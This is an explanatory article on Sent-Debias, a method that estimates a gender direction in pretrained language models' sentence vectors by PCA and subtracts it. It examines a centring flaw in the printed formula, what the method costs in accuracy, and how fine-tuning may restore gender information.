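# Sent-Debias: removing a gender subspace from language model representations, and what it costs in accuracy

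## What problem was Sent-Debias built to solve?

Sent-Debias is a method for reducing gender bias in the vectors that a pretrained language model computes for sentences. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020), Liang, Li and colleagues showed how to estimate the direction in vector space along which male and female versions of the same sentence differ, and how to subtract the part of each sentence's vector that lies along that direction. Scores on bias tests often fall afterwards, but researchers disagree about how meaningful the drop is. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021), Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy tested five debiasing methods, including Sent-Debias. They found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard to tell whether the debiasing had worked. Accuracy on language understanding tasks changed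 little. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Trhlik, Caines and Buttery argue that such corrections often just hide bias from simple tests.

### How a language model represents a sentence

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called its hidden state, using information from the surrounding tokens. The version of Google's BERT that Liang and colleagues used has twelve layers, and each hidden state contains 768 numbers.

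Older word embeddings, such as word2vec, give each word a single fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that one vector for "man" therefore has to cover a male person, the exclamation "oh man!" and the verb in "man the station". A language model computes a separate hidden state for each occurrence of a word in a sentence, so these three uses get different vectors.

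Many applications need a single vector for the whole sentence, called a sentence representation. One way to get it is to average the tokens' final hidden states. Another is to use the special marker that BERT places in front of every input. BERT's designers let the marker's final hidden state stand for the whole text in classification tasks, but warned in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model has been trained further on a task. Liang and colleagues nevertheless used BERT's "pooled output", which is computed from that hidden state, as the sentence representation in all their BERT experiments, including those on the model as Google released it. For ELMo, an older model, they averaged over the tokens when estimating the gender direction. These sentence representations are rather different, so a direction estimated for one may not suit another.

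Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts a missing or following word in passages from a very large collection of writing. This needs no labelled data because the passages already contain the correct words. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. It takes much less computation than pretraining. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that anyone with their pretrained model could reproduce all their task results within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI processor. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, and therefore its hidden states.

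Three models come up throughout the early work on Sent-Debias:

- ELMo, from Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, combines two recurrent networks, one predicting the next token from left to right and one predicting the previous token from right to left. Users normally freeze its weights and feed its vectors to a separate task model.
- BERT is a Transformer, a network in which every token can draw directly on every other. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in books and Wikipedia articles and trained the model to fill them in from the context on both sides.
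- GPT-2 is a Transformer that predicts the next word from the preceding words only. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

All three are small and old now. Trhlik and colleagues put the growth in parameter counts since 2019 at roughly a thousandfold.

### What "gender bias" means here

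In this literature, "gender bias" usually refers to stereotyped associations in a model's vectors. Vectors for related words lie close together, and differences between vectors can carry meaning. For example, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. In a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, the occupations nearest to "she" included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest to "he" included maestro, philosopher and architect. The embedding completed the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse".

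Bias in a model's vectors is different from unequal treatment in an application, such as a hiring classifier that rejects more qualified women than qualified men. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) calls measurements on the vectors intrinsic and measurements of unequal performance extrinsic. One of its examples is the sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". A system that works out whom a pronoun refers to shows extrinsic bias if it fails to connect "she" with the farmer but succeeds when the pronoun is "he".

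Papers on bias often cite one kind of harm as their motive but measure another. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted them by type of harm. Representational harms include stereotyping and demeaning a group, while allocational harms involve the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to appeal to later effects that nobody had measured. Liang and colleagues' paper partly fits this pattern, since its introduction mentions healthcare, legal systems and unfair discrimination against users, but its bias tests measure associations between sentence vectors. Blodgett and colleagues would add that stereotyping is a harm in its own right,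 so a method that reduced only stereotyping would still be worth having.

The evidence so far gives little support for inferring unequal treatment from these associations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared measures of the two across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation, though they worked with the older fixed word vectors. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes later findings as mixed, with stronger links in some work on prompted models and on summarization. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames that suggest social class. Seven of them associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than common surnames, but the strength of the association did not reliably predict which models favoured elite surnames in decisions. The study concerns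 class rather than gender, and its correlation is based on only eight models.

A language model's score for gender stereotyping does not necessarily show which gender its decisions favour. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers so that software can act on the top one. In yes/no decisions about loans, visas and similar matters, where only the person's stated gender changed, five of the six gave women slightly better odds than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. One of those five, IBM's granite-switch, also gave stereotyped answers. When questions gave no evidence about which of two people was meant, 76% of its answers that named someone named the stereotyped person.

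### Two genders and one language

Liang and colleagues recognise that gender is not binary, but follow earlier research in using only male and female terms. They also applied the method to religion, with Jewish, Christian and Muslim terms, so it can handle more than two groups. They acknowledge that all their experiments are in English.

Both limits matter in practice. Havinga, who did include non-binary people, found that the gap between the models' answers about men and about non-binary people was about as large as the gap between their answers about men and about women, or larger. Language matters because many languages give every noun a grammatical gender, and nouns of the same gender tend to lie closer together in vector space whatever they mean. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues encountered this problem in Spanish, where the usual test words for science (*ciencia*, *geometría*) and for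 art (*escultura*, *novela*) are almost all feminine. A gender direction estimated in such a language could easily mix grammar with stereotype. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) applied the method to Dutch, but most of the evidence on Sent-Debias concerns English.

### The word-level predecessor

Sent-Debias extends Hard-Debias, a method that Bolukbasi and colleagues devised for fixed word vectors. They took ten pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in gender, such as she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences do not point in exactly the same direction, partly because words like "man" have several uses, so they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation. They scaled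 it to length one and used it as the gender direction, written $g$.

The next step, neutralize, applies to words that should carry no gender, such as "nurse" or "babysit". For a word with vector $w$, the product $w \cdot g$ measures how far the vector extends along the gender direction. Neutralizing subtracts that part and rescales the remainder to length one:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

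The new vector has no component along $g$, but it can still be closer to one word of a gendered pair than to the other, because the two words also differ in other ways. "Babysit", for example, was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Part of that gap came from the "grandmother" vector itself and would remain after "babysit" was neutralized.

Equalize deals with the remaining gap. It takes a pair such as grandmother and grandfather, removes the gender component from both, and replaces what is left of each with their average, $\nu$. It then puts gender back in equal and opposite amounts:

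$$e_{\pm} = \nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\; g$$

The two words now differ only along $g$, so every neutralized word is equally far from both. But equalizing "grandfather" and "grandmother" also erases a useful distinction, since English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had to decide which words to leave alone, such as "grandmother" and "queen", which are gendered by definition. They used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gender-specific words from a vocabulary of 26,377. They then trained a classifier on that list and ran it over the full embedding of three million words and phrases, which brought the total to 6,449. They treated everything else as neutral. They admitted that the choice of words is partly subjective.

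The method did well in its original paper's tests. Crowd workers rated the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies before and after debiasing, and the share that a majority judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The doctor analogy now returned "physician". Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

### Why sentences needed a new method

By 2020 many developers had moved from fixed word vectors to models like BERT, and Hard-Debias could not be applied to these models directly. Other researchers had measured bias in sentence representations, but according to Liang and colleagues, none had removed it from a pretrained model. They wrote that existing remedies required changing the training data or the underlying word vectors and then retraining.

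One problem was the amount of computation needed for retraining. A single machine can retrain a set of word vectors within a few hours, whereas Liang and colleagues wrote that the best sentence encoders take hundreds of machines several weeks. Most users can't repeat that whenever somebody discovers a new bias. The figure looks too high for BERT, which Devlin and colleagues pretrained in four days, using 16 TPU chips for the base version, the one Liang and colleagues used, and 64 for the large version. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because Trhlik and colleagues estimate that one pretraining run for a BERT-style model takes more than 500 GPU-hours on current hardware, and today's leading models are far larger than BERT.

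Debiasing after training is appealing because it avoids retraining. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects the vectors before an application uses them. It still takes some extra work, because fine-tuning changes the hidden states, and Liang and colleagues had to re-estimate the gender direction each time they fine-tuned BERT on a new task. Trhlik and colleagues also question whether the computation required is a good reason for researchers to avoid retraining. They trained a small BERT-like model in about 30 GPU-hours and found that it responded to debiasing much as BERT does, which makes experiments on cleaner training data practical, at least for research.

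The second reason was that Hard-Debias relies at every step on a finite vocabulary, and nobody can list all sentences. BERT also has no fixed vector for "he" or "she" to subtract, since the hidden state changes with the surrounding words. Liang and colleagues therefore replaced word pairs with pairs of whole sentences, taken from real text and identical except for the gendered words.

No one can list all the sentences that should keep their gender. "She gave birth to me" should, and "I am a doctor" has none to keep, but no dictionary sorts the countless sentences in between. In their accuracy tests, Liang and colleagues removed the gender component from every sentence, and acknowledged that this could hurt performance on data with many sentences that are properly about men or women. They dropped the equalize step because it would require finding every sentence in which "man" and "woman" could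 be swapped. They kept Hard-Debias's method of estimating a gender direction and subtracting it, but not the word list that had exempted words like "grandmother".

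## How does Sent-Debias find a gender direction and subtract it?

Sent-Debias requires a pretrained model, a short list of gendered words and a lot of ordinary text. Liang and colleagues turn the word list into pairs of sentences and run every sentence through the model. They use PCA to find the direction along which the male and female versions differ, then subtract that direction from the sentence representations an application will use. Estimating the direction requires no labelled examples or further training. However, the formula printed in the paper, taken literally, removes the average gender difference that PCA is meant to find before PCA is applied.

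### From ten word pairs to thousands of sentence pairs

The gender list has ten pairs: man and woman, boy and girl, he and she, father and mother, son and daughter, guy and gal, male and female, his and her, himself and herself, John and Mary. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same ten for Hard-Debias, the word-level method. The two words in a pair should mean the same thing apart from gender. For religion, Liang and colleagues used triples such as synagogue, church and mosque. The method works the same way for any number of groups $d$, which is 2 for gender.

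They then search a collection of texts for sentences that contain a word on the list, and copy each sentence, replacing the word with its partner. For example, they pair a line of sitcom dialogue about "the man I love" with a copy about "the woman I love". *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* illustrates the same step with "She is the best friend of Obama", which becomes "He is the best friend of Obama". Liang and colleagues call the surrounding sentence a template. One word can appear in thousands of sentences, so ten word pairs produce a far larger number of sentence pairs, $n$.

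Liang and colleagues used natural text rather than simpler stock phrases like "This is a man" and "This is a woman", which other researchers had used to measure bias. They chose it because they suppose that a single gender subspace exists across all possible sentences, so that the same direction separates "The boy is coding" from "The girl is coding" and also applies to sentences about boys and girls at a playground. The vectors for any one pair of sentences will differ in other ways too. For instance, if girls who code are rare in the training text, the vector for "The girl is coding" may also reflect that the sentence is unusual. Across many different contexts, these other differences should point in many different directions, while the difference that every pair shares adds up.

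Hard-Debias made a similar assumption for words, that gender bias lies in a linear subspace. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) points out that Bolukbasi and colleagues never stated this assumption, and that there is no obvious reason why a complicated social phenomenon should fit it. The paper tested the assumption on fixed word vectors with a nonlinear version of Hard-Debias and found that a linear subspace captured gender bias well. This result is encouraging for Sent-Debias, but sentences are a much harder case than words with one fixed vector each.

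Liang and colleagues took their templates from five sources, which they chose to differ in topic, formality and medium:

| Source | Kind of text | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles; they used the first 10% | 24.0 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | Written film reviews | 19.2 |
| Reddit | Online discussions of politics, electronics and relationships | 13.6 |
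| MELD | Dialogue from the television series *Friends* | 8.1 |
| POM | Spoken opinions from online review videos | 16.0 |

Swapping words mechanically can produce faulty sentences. The list pairs "her" with "his" and leaves out "him", so a literal swap would turn "I met her" into "I met his". A sentence about John F. Kennedy would become one about Mary F. Kennedy. "She gave birth to me" would become "He gave birth to me", which changes the sentence's plausibility as well as its gender, and the difference between the two vectors would presumably reflect both. Liang and colleagues do not describe any filter for such cases. Among thousands of pairs, most of these errors are probably harmless, as long as they don't all shift the vectors in the same direction.

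### Finding the direction

The model now computes a vector for every sentence. Write $M_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for its trained weights, and $s_1^{(i)}$ and $s_2^{(i)}$ for the male and female versions of sentence number $i$. The male vectors form one set and the female vectors another:

$$\mathcal{R}_1 = \{M_\theta(s_1^{(i)})\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_2 = \{M_\theta(s_2^{(i)})\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

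PCA takes a collection of vectors centred on zero and looks for the direction in which they spread out most. More exactly, it finds the vector $v_1$ of length one for which the sum of $\langle x, v_1 \rangle^2$ over all the vectors $x$ is largest. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far $x$ extends along $v_1$. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, calls it $v_2$, and so on. The gender subspace $V$ consists of the first $k$ of these directions. Liang and colleagues define it as

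$$V = \mathrm{PCA}_k\left(\bigcup_{j=1}^{d}\ \bigcup_{w \in \mathcal{R}_j} (w - \mu_j)\right), \qquad \mu_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_j|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{R}_j} w$$

Here $w$ is one sentence's vector, $|\mathcal{R}_j|$ is the number of vectors in set $j$, and $\mu_j$ is their average. The union signs mean that PCA runs on the pooled vectors from all the sets, after each set's average is subtracted from its vectors.

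The user chooses $k$, the number of dimensions in the subspace. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package that includes Sent-Debias, notes that the subspace usually has one dimension, in which case $V$ is a gender direction. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended Hard-Debias to race and religion, and suggested choosing $k$ based on how much variation each direction accounts for. A larger subspace removes more, and in their word vectors this weakened the tendency of words with similar original bias to stay close together after debiasing. But each extra direction accounts for less of the variation between the groups, and is more likely to contain something unrelated to gender.

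### Which average to subtract

Researchers routinely subtract an average before running PCA, a step known as centring. In Sent-Debias, the choice of average determines whether the method finds a gender direction.

In the printed formula, $\mu_1$ is the average of the male sentences and $\mu_2$ the average of the female ones. Subtracting each average from its own group gives both groups the same centre, which removes the average difference between them. PCA can then find only differences among sentences within each group, such as topic, length or style. Liang and colleagues write that the two sets should differ only in gender, so it is odd to subtract the average difference between them.

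The alternative is to centre each pair by subtracting its own average from both vectors. The two versions of a sentence share nearly all their words, so their average contains most of what they have in common, including the topic. Subtracting it leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions and differ mainly in gender.

A small example with three-number vectors shows how much this matters. Suppose that the first number represents gender, the third represents topic (1 for films and −1 for politics), and the second is a minor difference that varies from sentence to sentence. There are two sentence pairs, one for each topic:

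| Sentence | Original vector | Centred on its pair | Centred on its gender group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, male | (1, 0.2, 1) | (1, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2, 1) |
| Films, female | (−1, −0.2, 1) | (−1, −0.2, 0) | (0, −0.2, 1) |
| Politics, male | (1, −0.2, −1) | (1, −0.2, 0) | (0, −0.2, −1) |
| Politics, female | (−1, 0.2, −1) | (−1, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2, −1) |

Pair centring subtracts each pair's average, which is (0, 0, 1) for the films pair and (0, 0, −1) for the politics pair, and this removes the topic. The squares of the remaining numbers add up to 4 on the first axis, 0.16 on the second and 0 on the third. PCA therefore gives the first axis, gender, which accounts for 96% of the variation.

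The male sentences average (1, 0, 0) and the female sentences average (−1, 0, 0), so subtracting each group's own average removes the gender difference. The sums of squares along the three axes are then 0, 0.16 and 4, so PCA picks the third axis as the "gender direction", even though that axis separates sentences about films from sentences about politics.

The same thing happens with any number of pairs. Let $c_i$ be the average of pair $i$ and $d_i$ the male vector minus the female vector, and let $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{d}$ be the averages of these over all pairs. PCA depends only on the matrix formed by multiplying each centred vector by its own transpose and adding up the results. For the two kinds of centring, this matrix is

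$$C_{\text{pair}} = \frac{n}{2}\,\bar{d}\,\bar{d}^{\top} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})(d_i - \bar{d})^{\top}$$

$$C_{\text{group}} = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - \bar{c})(c_i - \bar{c})^{\top} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})(d_i - \bar{d})^{\top}$$

Both contain the last term, which describes how the gender difference varies from one sentence to another. Only pair centring keeps the average gender difference, $\bar{d}$. Group centring replaces it with the variation between sentence pairs, $c_i - \bar{c}$. A collection that ranges from Wikipedia to *Friends* has a lot of this variation, so the diversity that Liang and colleagues wanted would make the literal formula worse. The calculation does not select for gender, though the resulting direction could still overlap with it by accident if sentences on some topics also happened to lie further towards the male side.

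Earlier work on word vectors used pair centring. Manzini and colleagues give an almost identical formula, but each of their sets contains words that differ in the protected attribute, such as {he, she}, so the average of a set is the average of a pair. Each of Liang and colleagues' sets contains either all the male sentences or all the female ones. The two papers share a co-author, Yao Chong Lim, and Liang and colleagues seem to have carried the formula over and regrouped the vectors without adjusting the average, though this is a guess from the notation.

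Hard-Debias has a similar mismatch between text and code. Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements the method, contains a comment saying that the original article's description is mistaken. According to the article, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied PCA to the ten difference vectors, but their program subtracts each pair's centre from both of its words and applies PCA to the twenty resulting vectors. The two procedures are equivalent if PCA does not centre its input, but standard routines subtract the input's average first. This doesn't change the twenty vectors, because each pair adds up to zero, but when the ten differences all run from female to male, it removes $\bar{d}$, the direction the user wants to find. In the example, the differences are (2, 0.4, 0) and (2, −0.4, 0), and a standard routine would choose the second axis.

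Later papers have followed both conventions. *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022), a study of word vectors, describes subtracting the average of each masculine and feminine pair. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), which tested several debiasing methods on text classification, repeats the group average in its formula for Sent-Debias, though the code used may differ from the formula.

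The readme that Liang and colleagues published with their code gives the commands for fine-tuning BERT, switching debiasing on and running the bias tests, but does not mention which average the program subtracts. Pair centring seems more likely, because it matches the method's description and what its predecessors did. If the program did follow the printed formula, the published results would come from removing some general difference between sentences, and any improvement in bias scores would need another explanation. The source files are public, so anyone reusing them can check the lines just before the PCA.

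You can also test any implementation by taking the difference between the two versions of each sentence and measuring how far it extends, on average, along the estimated direction. In the example, the average is 2 for the direction from pair centring and 0 for the one from group centring. Responsibly has a different safeguard. It stops with an error if the first direction accounts for less than half of the variation. That would catch a list of pairs with no dominant common difference, but not the centring mistake, because the wrong direction in the example also accounts for 96% of the variation.

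### Subtracting the direction

Once the subspace is known, the correction takes two lines. For a sentence representation $h$, Liang and colleagues compute its projection onto the subspace, $h_V$, and subtract it to get the debiased vector $\hat{h}$:

$$h_V = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle h, v_j \rangle\, v_j, \qquad \hat{h} = h - h_V$$

In this formula $j$ counts the $k$ directions in the subspace, whereas in the previous one it counted the groups. With a single direction $v$, the calculation is $\hat{h} = h - \langle h, v \rangle v$. For the vector (0.6, 0.5, −0.3) and the gender direction (1, 0, 0) from the example, the dot product is 0.6, so the projection is (0.6, 0, 0) and the debiased vector is (0, 0.5, −0.3). Using the direction from group centring, (0, 0, 1), would have given (0.6, 0.5, 0), which removes the topic component and leaves the gender component unchanged.

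PCA can return a direction pointing towards either the male or the female side, but the correction is the same either way. Reversing $v$ also reverses the sign of the dot product, so the subtracted vector doesn't change. Applying the correction a second time has no effect, because the first application already removed the component along $v$.

The calculation is also linear, so removing a direction from every token's vector removes it from their average too. This is convenient for ELMo, because Liang and colleagues estimated its gender direction from the average of a sentence's token vectors but subtracted it from each token's vector separately. The direction may still be a poor description of gender in any particular token.

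Hard-Debias rescales each word vector to length one after the subtraction. The formula for Sent-Debias has no such step, so the vectors get shorter. The example vector shrinks from a length of about 0.84 to 0.58. Liang and colleagues note that debiased vectors are at right angles to the gender subspace whatever their length, and they describe such vectors as containing no bias. This is true by their definition of bias as the part of a vector that lies in the estimated subspace.

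With this definition, Sent-Debias can also skip Hard-Debias's equalize step, which makes every neutral word equally distant from both words of a pair. That step can't be carried out for sentences because the number of possible sentences is unlimited.

Without that step, the two versions of a sentence generally still differ after the subtraction. In the example, the films pair becomes (0, 0.2, 1) for the male version and (0, −0.2, 1) for the female. The debiased vector (0, 0.5, −0.3) is closer to the male version of this pair, at a distance of 1.33 against 1.48, but closer to the female version of the politics pair. The leftover differences cancel out here because I chose numbers that make the average gender difference lie exactly along the first axis.

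 With real sentence vectors there is no reason to expect such neat cancellation.

### How many sentences, and from where

Liang and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the number and variety of templates matter. In both, they debiased versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned on a task, then computed the average size of six SEAT effects. SEAT tests how strongly sentence vectors associate gender with stereotyped topics, and zero means no measured association.

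The first experiment varied the amount of text from a single source by dividing 13,750 WikiText-2 templates into five parts of 2,750 and estimating the gender subspace from every combination of one to five parts. For BERT fine-tuned to judge film reviews (the SST-2 task), the average effect fell as the number of templates grew. For BERT fine-tuned to decide whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), it fell at first and soon levelled off. The results also varied less among the larger combinations.

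The second experiment kept the total at 1,080 templates but split them evenly among one to four sources, drawn from Reddit, SST, POM and WikiText-2. The average effect again tended to fall as the number of sources grew, and the results for QNLI became more stable. A version of BERT fine-tuned to recognise grammatical sentences (CoLA) showed similar patterns in both experiments.

Some of the greater stability comes from the experiment's design, so it is weaker evidence that more text helps than it appears. Single parts of WikiText-2 have no templates in common, but any two different combinations of four parts share three quarters of their templates. There is only one way to use all five parts, or all four sources, so the results can't vary there. The fall in the average effect is better evidence, though Liang and colleagues only plot the trend and don't report a significance test.

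They also compared natural sentences with stock phrases on BERT without fine-tuning. The average effect was 0.354 before debiasing, 0.298 after debiasing with stock phrases and 0.256 with natural text. Stock phrases gave more than half the reduction that natural text did. Natural text did better even though SEAT's test sentences are short stock phrases, so one might have expected them to favour a direction estimated from stock phrases.

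### Sentences that are properly about women or men

Sent-Debias applies the same subtraction to every sentence. In the three-number example, it reduced the gap between the male and female sentences about films on the gender axis from 2 to 0. That is the intended result for "I am a doctor", but Liang and colleagues agree that sentences like "she gave birth to me" should keep their gender.

Hard-Debias could avoid much of this problem with its list of gendered words. *Bias Score*, a paper on measuring gender bias in sentences, attributes sentence debiasing's alteration of every representation to the lack of any way to recognise neutral sentences. Checking for gendered words would be a poor way to identify them. "I was pregnant at the time" contains none of the twenty words on Liang and colleagues' list, though the speaker's sex is relevant to it. "He is a nurse" contains one, but a developer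 might want to remove a stereotyped association with nursing while keeping the fact that this nurse is a man. The subtraction can't separate the two if they lie along the same direction.

Liang and colleagues suggest that after debiasing, a sentence's vector may no longer match its pronouns to the rest of the sentence, which could cause errors in a task like judging grammar.

*A Multi-tiered Approach to Debiasing Language Models*, a Stanford student project by Kansal, Chawla and Shankar, tried to keep more of the gender information. It estimated one direction from male examples and another from female examples, then set the sizes of a sentence's components along both directions to their average instead of removing the components. On a test of whether BERT prefers meaningful sentences to meaningless ones, this version scored 87.5% on the gender items, compared with 85.6% for the project's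 implementation of ordinary Sent-Debias and 85.7% for the original model.

The idea is reasonable, but their way of estimating the directions brings back the centring problem. A standard PCA routine given only male examples subtracts their average and finds how they differ from one another, which may have nothing to do with gender. For the two male sentences in the example, it would find a direction that is almost entirely topic. Their version of ordinary Sent-Debias pools the male and female vectors, and its formula shows no pair centring either. In the example, this produces a tie between gender and topic.

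Kansal and colleagues also report that their directions for gender, race and religion were very similar, and interpret this as a sign that the three biases share a common subspace. That could be right, but the directions would also look alike if all three mostly captured ordinary differences between sentences.

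## What does the subtraction change inside a working model?

Sent-Debias corrects vectors after they leave a model's last layer, so the earlier layers are unchanged and still carry gender information. *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* found this information in most of BERT's layers and in all of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) tried projections on BERT's internal representations instead.

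The effect of subtracting the gender subspace from the final representation depends on what follows the subtraction and on whether the earlier layers are still training. A classifier trained on fixed debiased vectors can't use the removed component. If the earlier layers keep training, they can encode the same information along another direction.

### Fine-tuning first or afterwards

Liang and colleagues report that they fine-tuned BERT on a task for three epochs (passes through the training data), estimated the gender direction again from the fine-tuned model, and trained a linear classifier on the debiased vectors. ELMo's weights were frozen, so they estimated its gender direction only once. They fed its debiased token vectors into an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which they trained for the task.

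Meade and colleagues instead estimated the direction from the pretrained model before fine-tuning it on GLUE, a set of English language understanding tasks.

| | Liang and colleagues (BERT) | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered word pairs | 10 | 57, including "him" and "her" |
| Source of sentences | Five collections, from Wikipedia to sitcom dialogue | 2.5% of an English Wikipedia dump |
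| Sentence representation | Pooled output | Average of the tokens' final hidden states |
| Direction estimated | After fine-tuning, for each task | Before fine-tuning |
| Trained afterwards | Linear classifier | The model and its classifier |

Meade and colleagues do not report in their appendix how many directions they removed or whether they kept the subtraction on during fine-tuning. They probably kept it on, because Sent-Debias changes no weights, and without the subtraction their "debiased" BERT would have been identical to ordinary BERT. In the instructions published with their code, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2022) also tell users to compute the subspace before running Sent-Debias on any benchmark. For GPT-2, the subtraction must act on individual tokens, because their language modelling test requires a prediction at every position. As with ELMo, a direction estimated from sentence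 averages may fit single tokens less well.

In the readme for Liang and colleagues' code, the command for fine-tuning "with debiasing" combines the options `--debias` and `--tune_bert` in one run. This suggests that BERT's weights were still changing while the subtraction was on. If so, their experiments were more like Meade and colleagues' than the paper implies.

The readme's instructions also involve fine-tuning one model with debiasing and another without, then running the bias tests on each. The published "before" and "after" scores for fine-tuned BERT may therefore come from two training runs. If so, the difference between them reflects both the subtraction and ordinary variation between runs. *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeating the same BERT fine-tuning run can change performance by up to 5%.

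Trhlik and colleagues avoided the problem by not fine-tuning the models. They subtracted the direction from the final hidden states of trained models with frozen weights and measured how the models' word predictions changed. They followed Meade and colleagues' implementation but described the Wikipedia sample as 2.5 million words rather than 2.5% of English Wikipedia. A 2.5% sample would contain tens of millions of words, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

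### What a classifier can still use

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. Write $a$ for the list of weights and $b$ for a constant; $h$ is again the original vector and $v$ the gender direction. On the debiased vector $\hat{h}$, the classifier's score is

$$a \cdot \hat{h} + b = a \cdot h - (h \cdot v)(a \cdot v) + b = \bigl(a - (a \cdot v)\,v\bigr) \cdot h + b$$

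The last form is a classifier on the original vectors with no weight along $v$. However large $a \cdot v$ becomes during training, it doesn't change any decision. A more complicated classifier can't recover the missing component directly either, because two vectors that differ only along $v$ become identical after the subtraction.

However, other directions may contain related information. If sentences about women also tend to score high on a second direction, a classifier can use that direction instead. Kenneweg and colleagues looked for such information in BERT models they had fine-tuned and then debiased. They froze each model, put occupations into neutral sentences, and trained a one-neuron predictor to estimate, from each sentence's vector, how stereotypically male or female people had rated the occupation.

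For BERT fine-tuned on CoLA, the grammar task, the predictor's mean squared error was 0.0068 before Sent-Debias and 0.0071 after. For SST-2, the film review task, it rose from 0.0047 to 0.0048. These increases are within the variation between runs, and all four errors are well below the 0.0197 that results from always guessing the average rating. The test can detect a successful removal, since Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it used, raised the error to about 0.016 on both tasks.

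Occupational stereotypes differ from the gender of a person in a sentence, so the direction that separates "he" sentences from "she" sentences may contain little of the stereotype about plumbers. A developer who wants to stop a classifier from using such stereotypes would get little help from Sent-Debias in this set-up.

### How fine-tuning can bring the information back

An encoder, the part of a model that computes the vectors, has more options while it is still training. Suppose that its final vector is $(g, t, 0)$, where $g$ is 1 for male and −1 for female sentences, $t$ represents the topic, and the third number is unused. Subtracting the first axis gives $(0, t, 0)$, with no trace of gender. Now suppose that fine-tuning adjusts the last layer slightly, so that it copies a tenth of $g$ into the third position:

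$$(g,\ t,\ 0.1g)\ \longrightarrow\ (0,\ t,\ 0.1g)$$

The subtraction works as designed, but a classifier with a weight of 10 on the third number recovers $g$ in full. The last layer can easily make this change because the layers below it still contain the information.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights to reduce errors on the task, so it will favour such a change only if gender helps. Gender should sometimes help, for instance when a model judging grammar has to match pronouns to people. Skewed training labels may have the same mathematical effect, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that labels in sentiment datasets correlate with gender.

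Re-estimating the gender direction after fine-tuning, as Liang and colleagues describe, could catch gender information that has moved. Subtracting the new direction would also change the vectors the classifier had learned to use, which is a reason to retrain the classifier afterwards.

It is less clear whether encoders do this with Sent-Debias. Meade and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning helps models relearn what a task requires, which would explain why debiasing hardly affected the models' GLUE scores. *MABEL* (2022) draws a similar inference from a task in which models predict people's occupations from short biographies. Several debiased models performed much like ordinary BERT, which the paper takes as a sign that fine-tuning can significantly change a model's representations. A simpler possible explanation for both results is that the tasks never required the removed information.

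*Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) has more direct evidence on debiasing in general. It measured bias in task performance after every 500 steps of fine-tuning, up to 5,500. Bias scores rose on every task for both debiased and ordinary models, and in some cases the debiased model was more biased even early on. The paper concludes that the models relearned bias from the task data, though it notes that Jin and colleagues (2021) had argued that fine-tuning leaves debiased models unaffected. Since scores also rose in ordinary models, the increase doesn't show that information bypassed a blocked direction. The models could have learned new associations from the task's examples.

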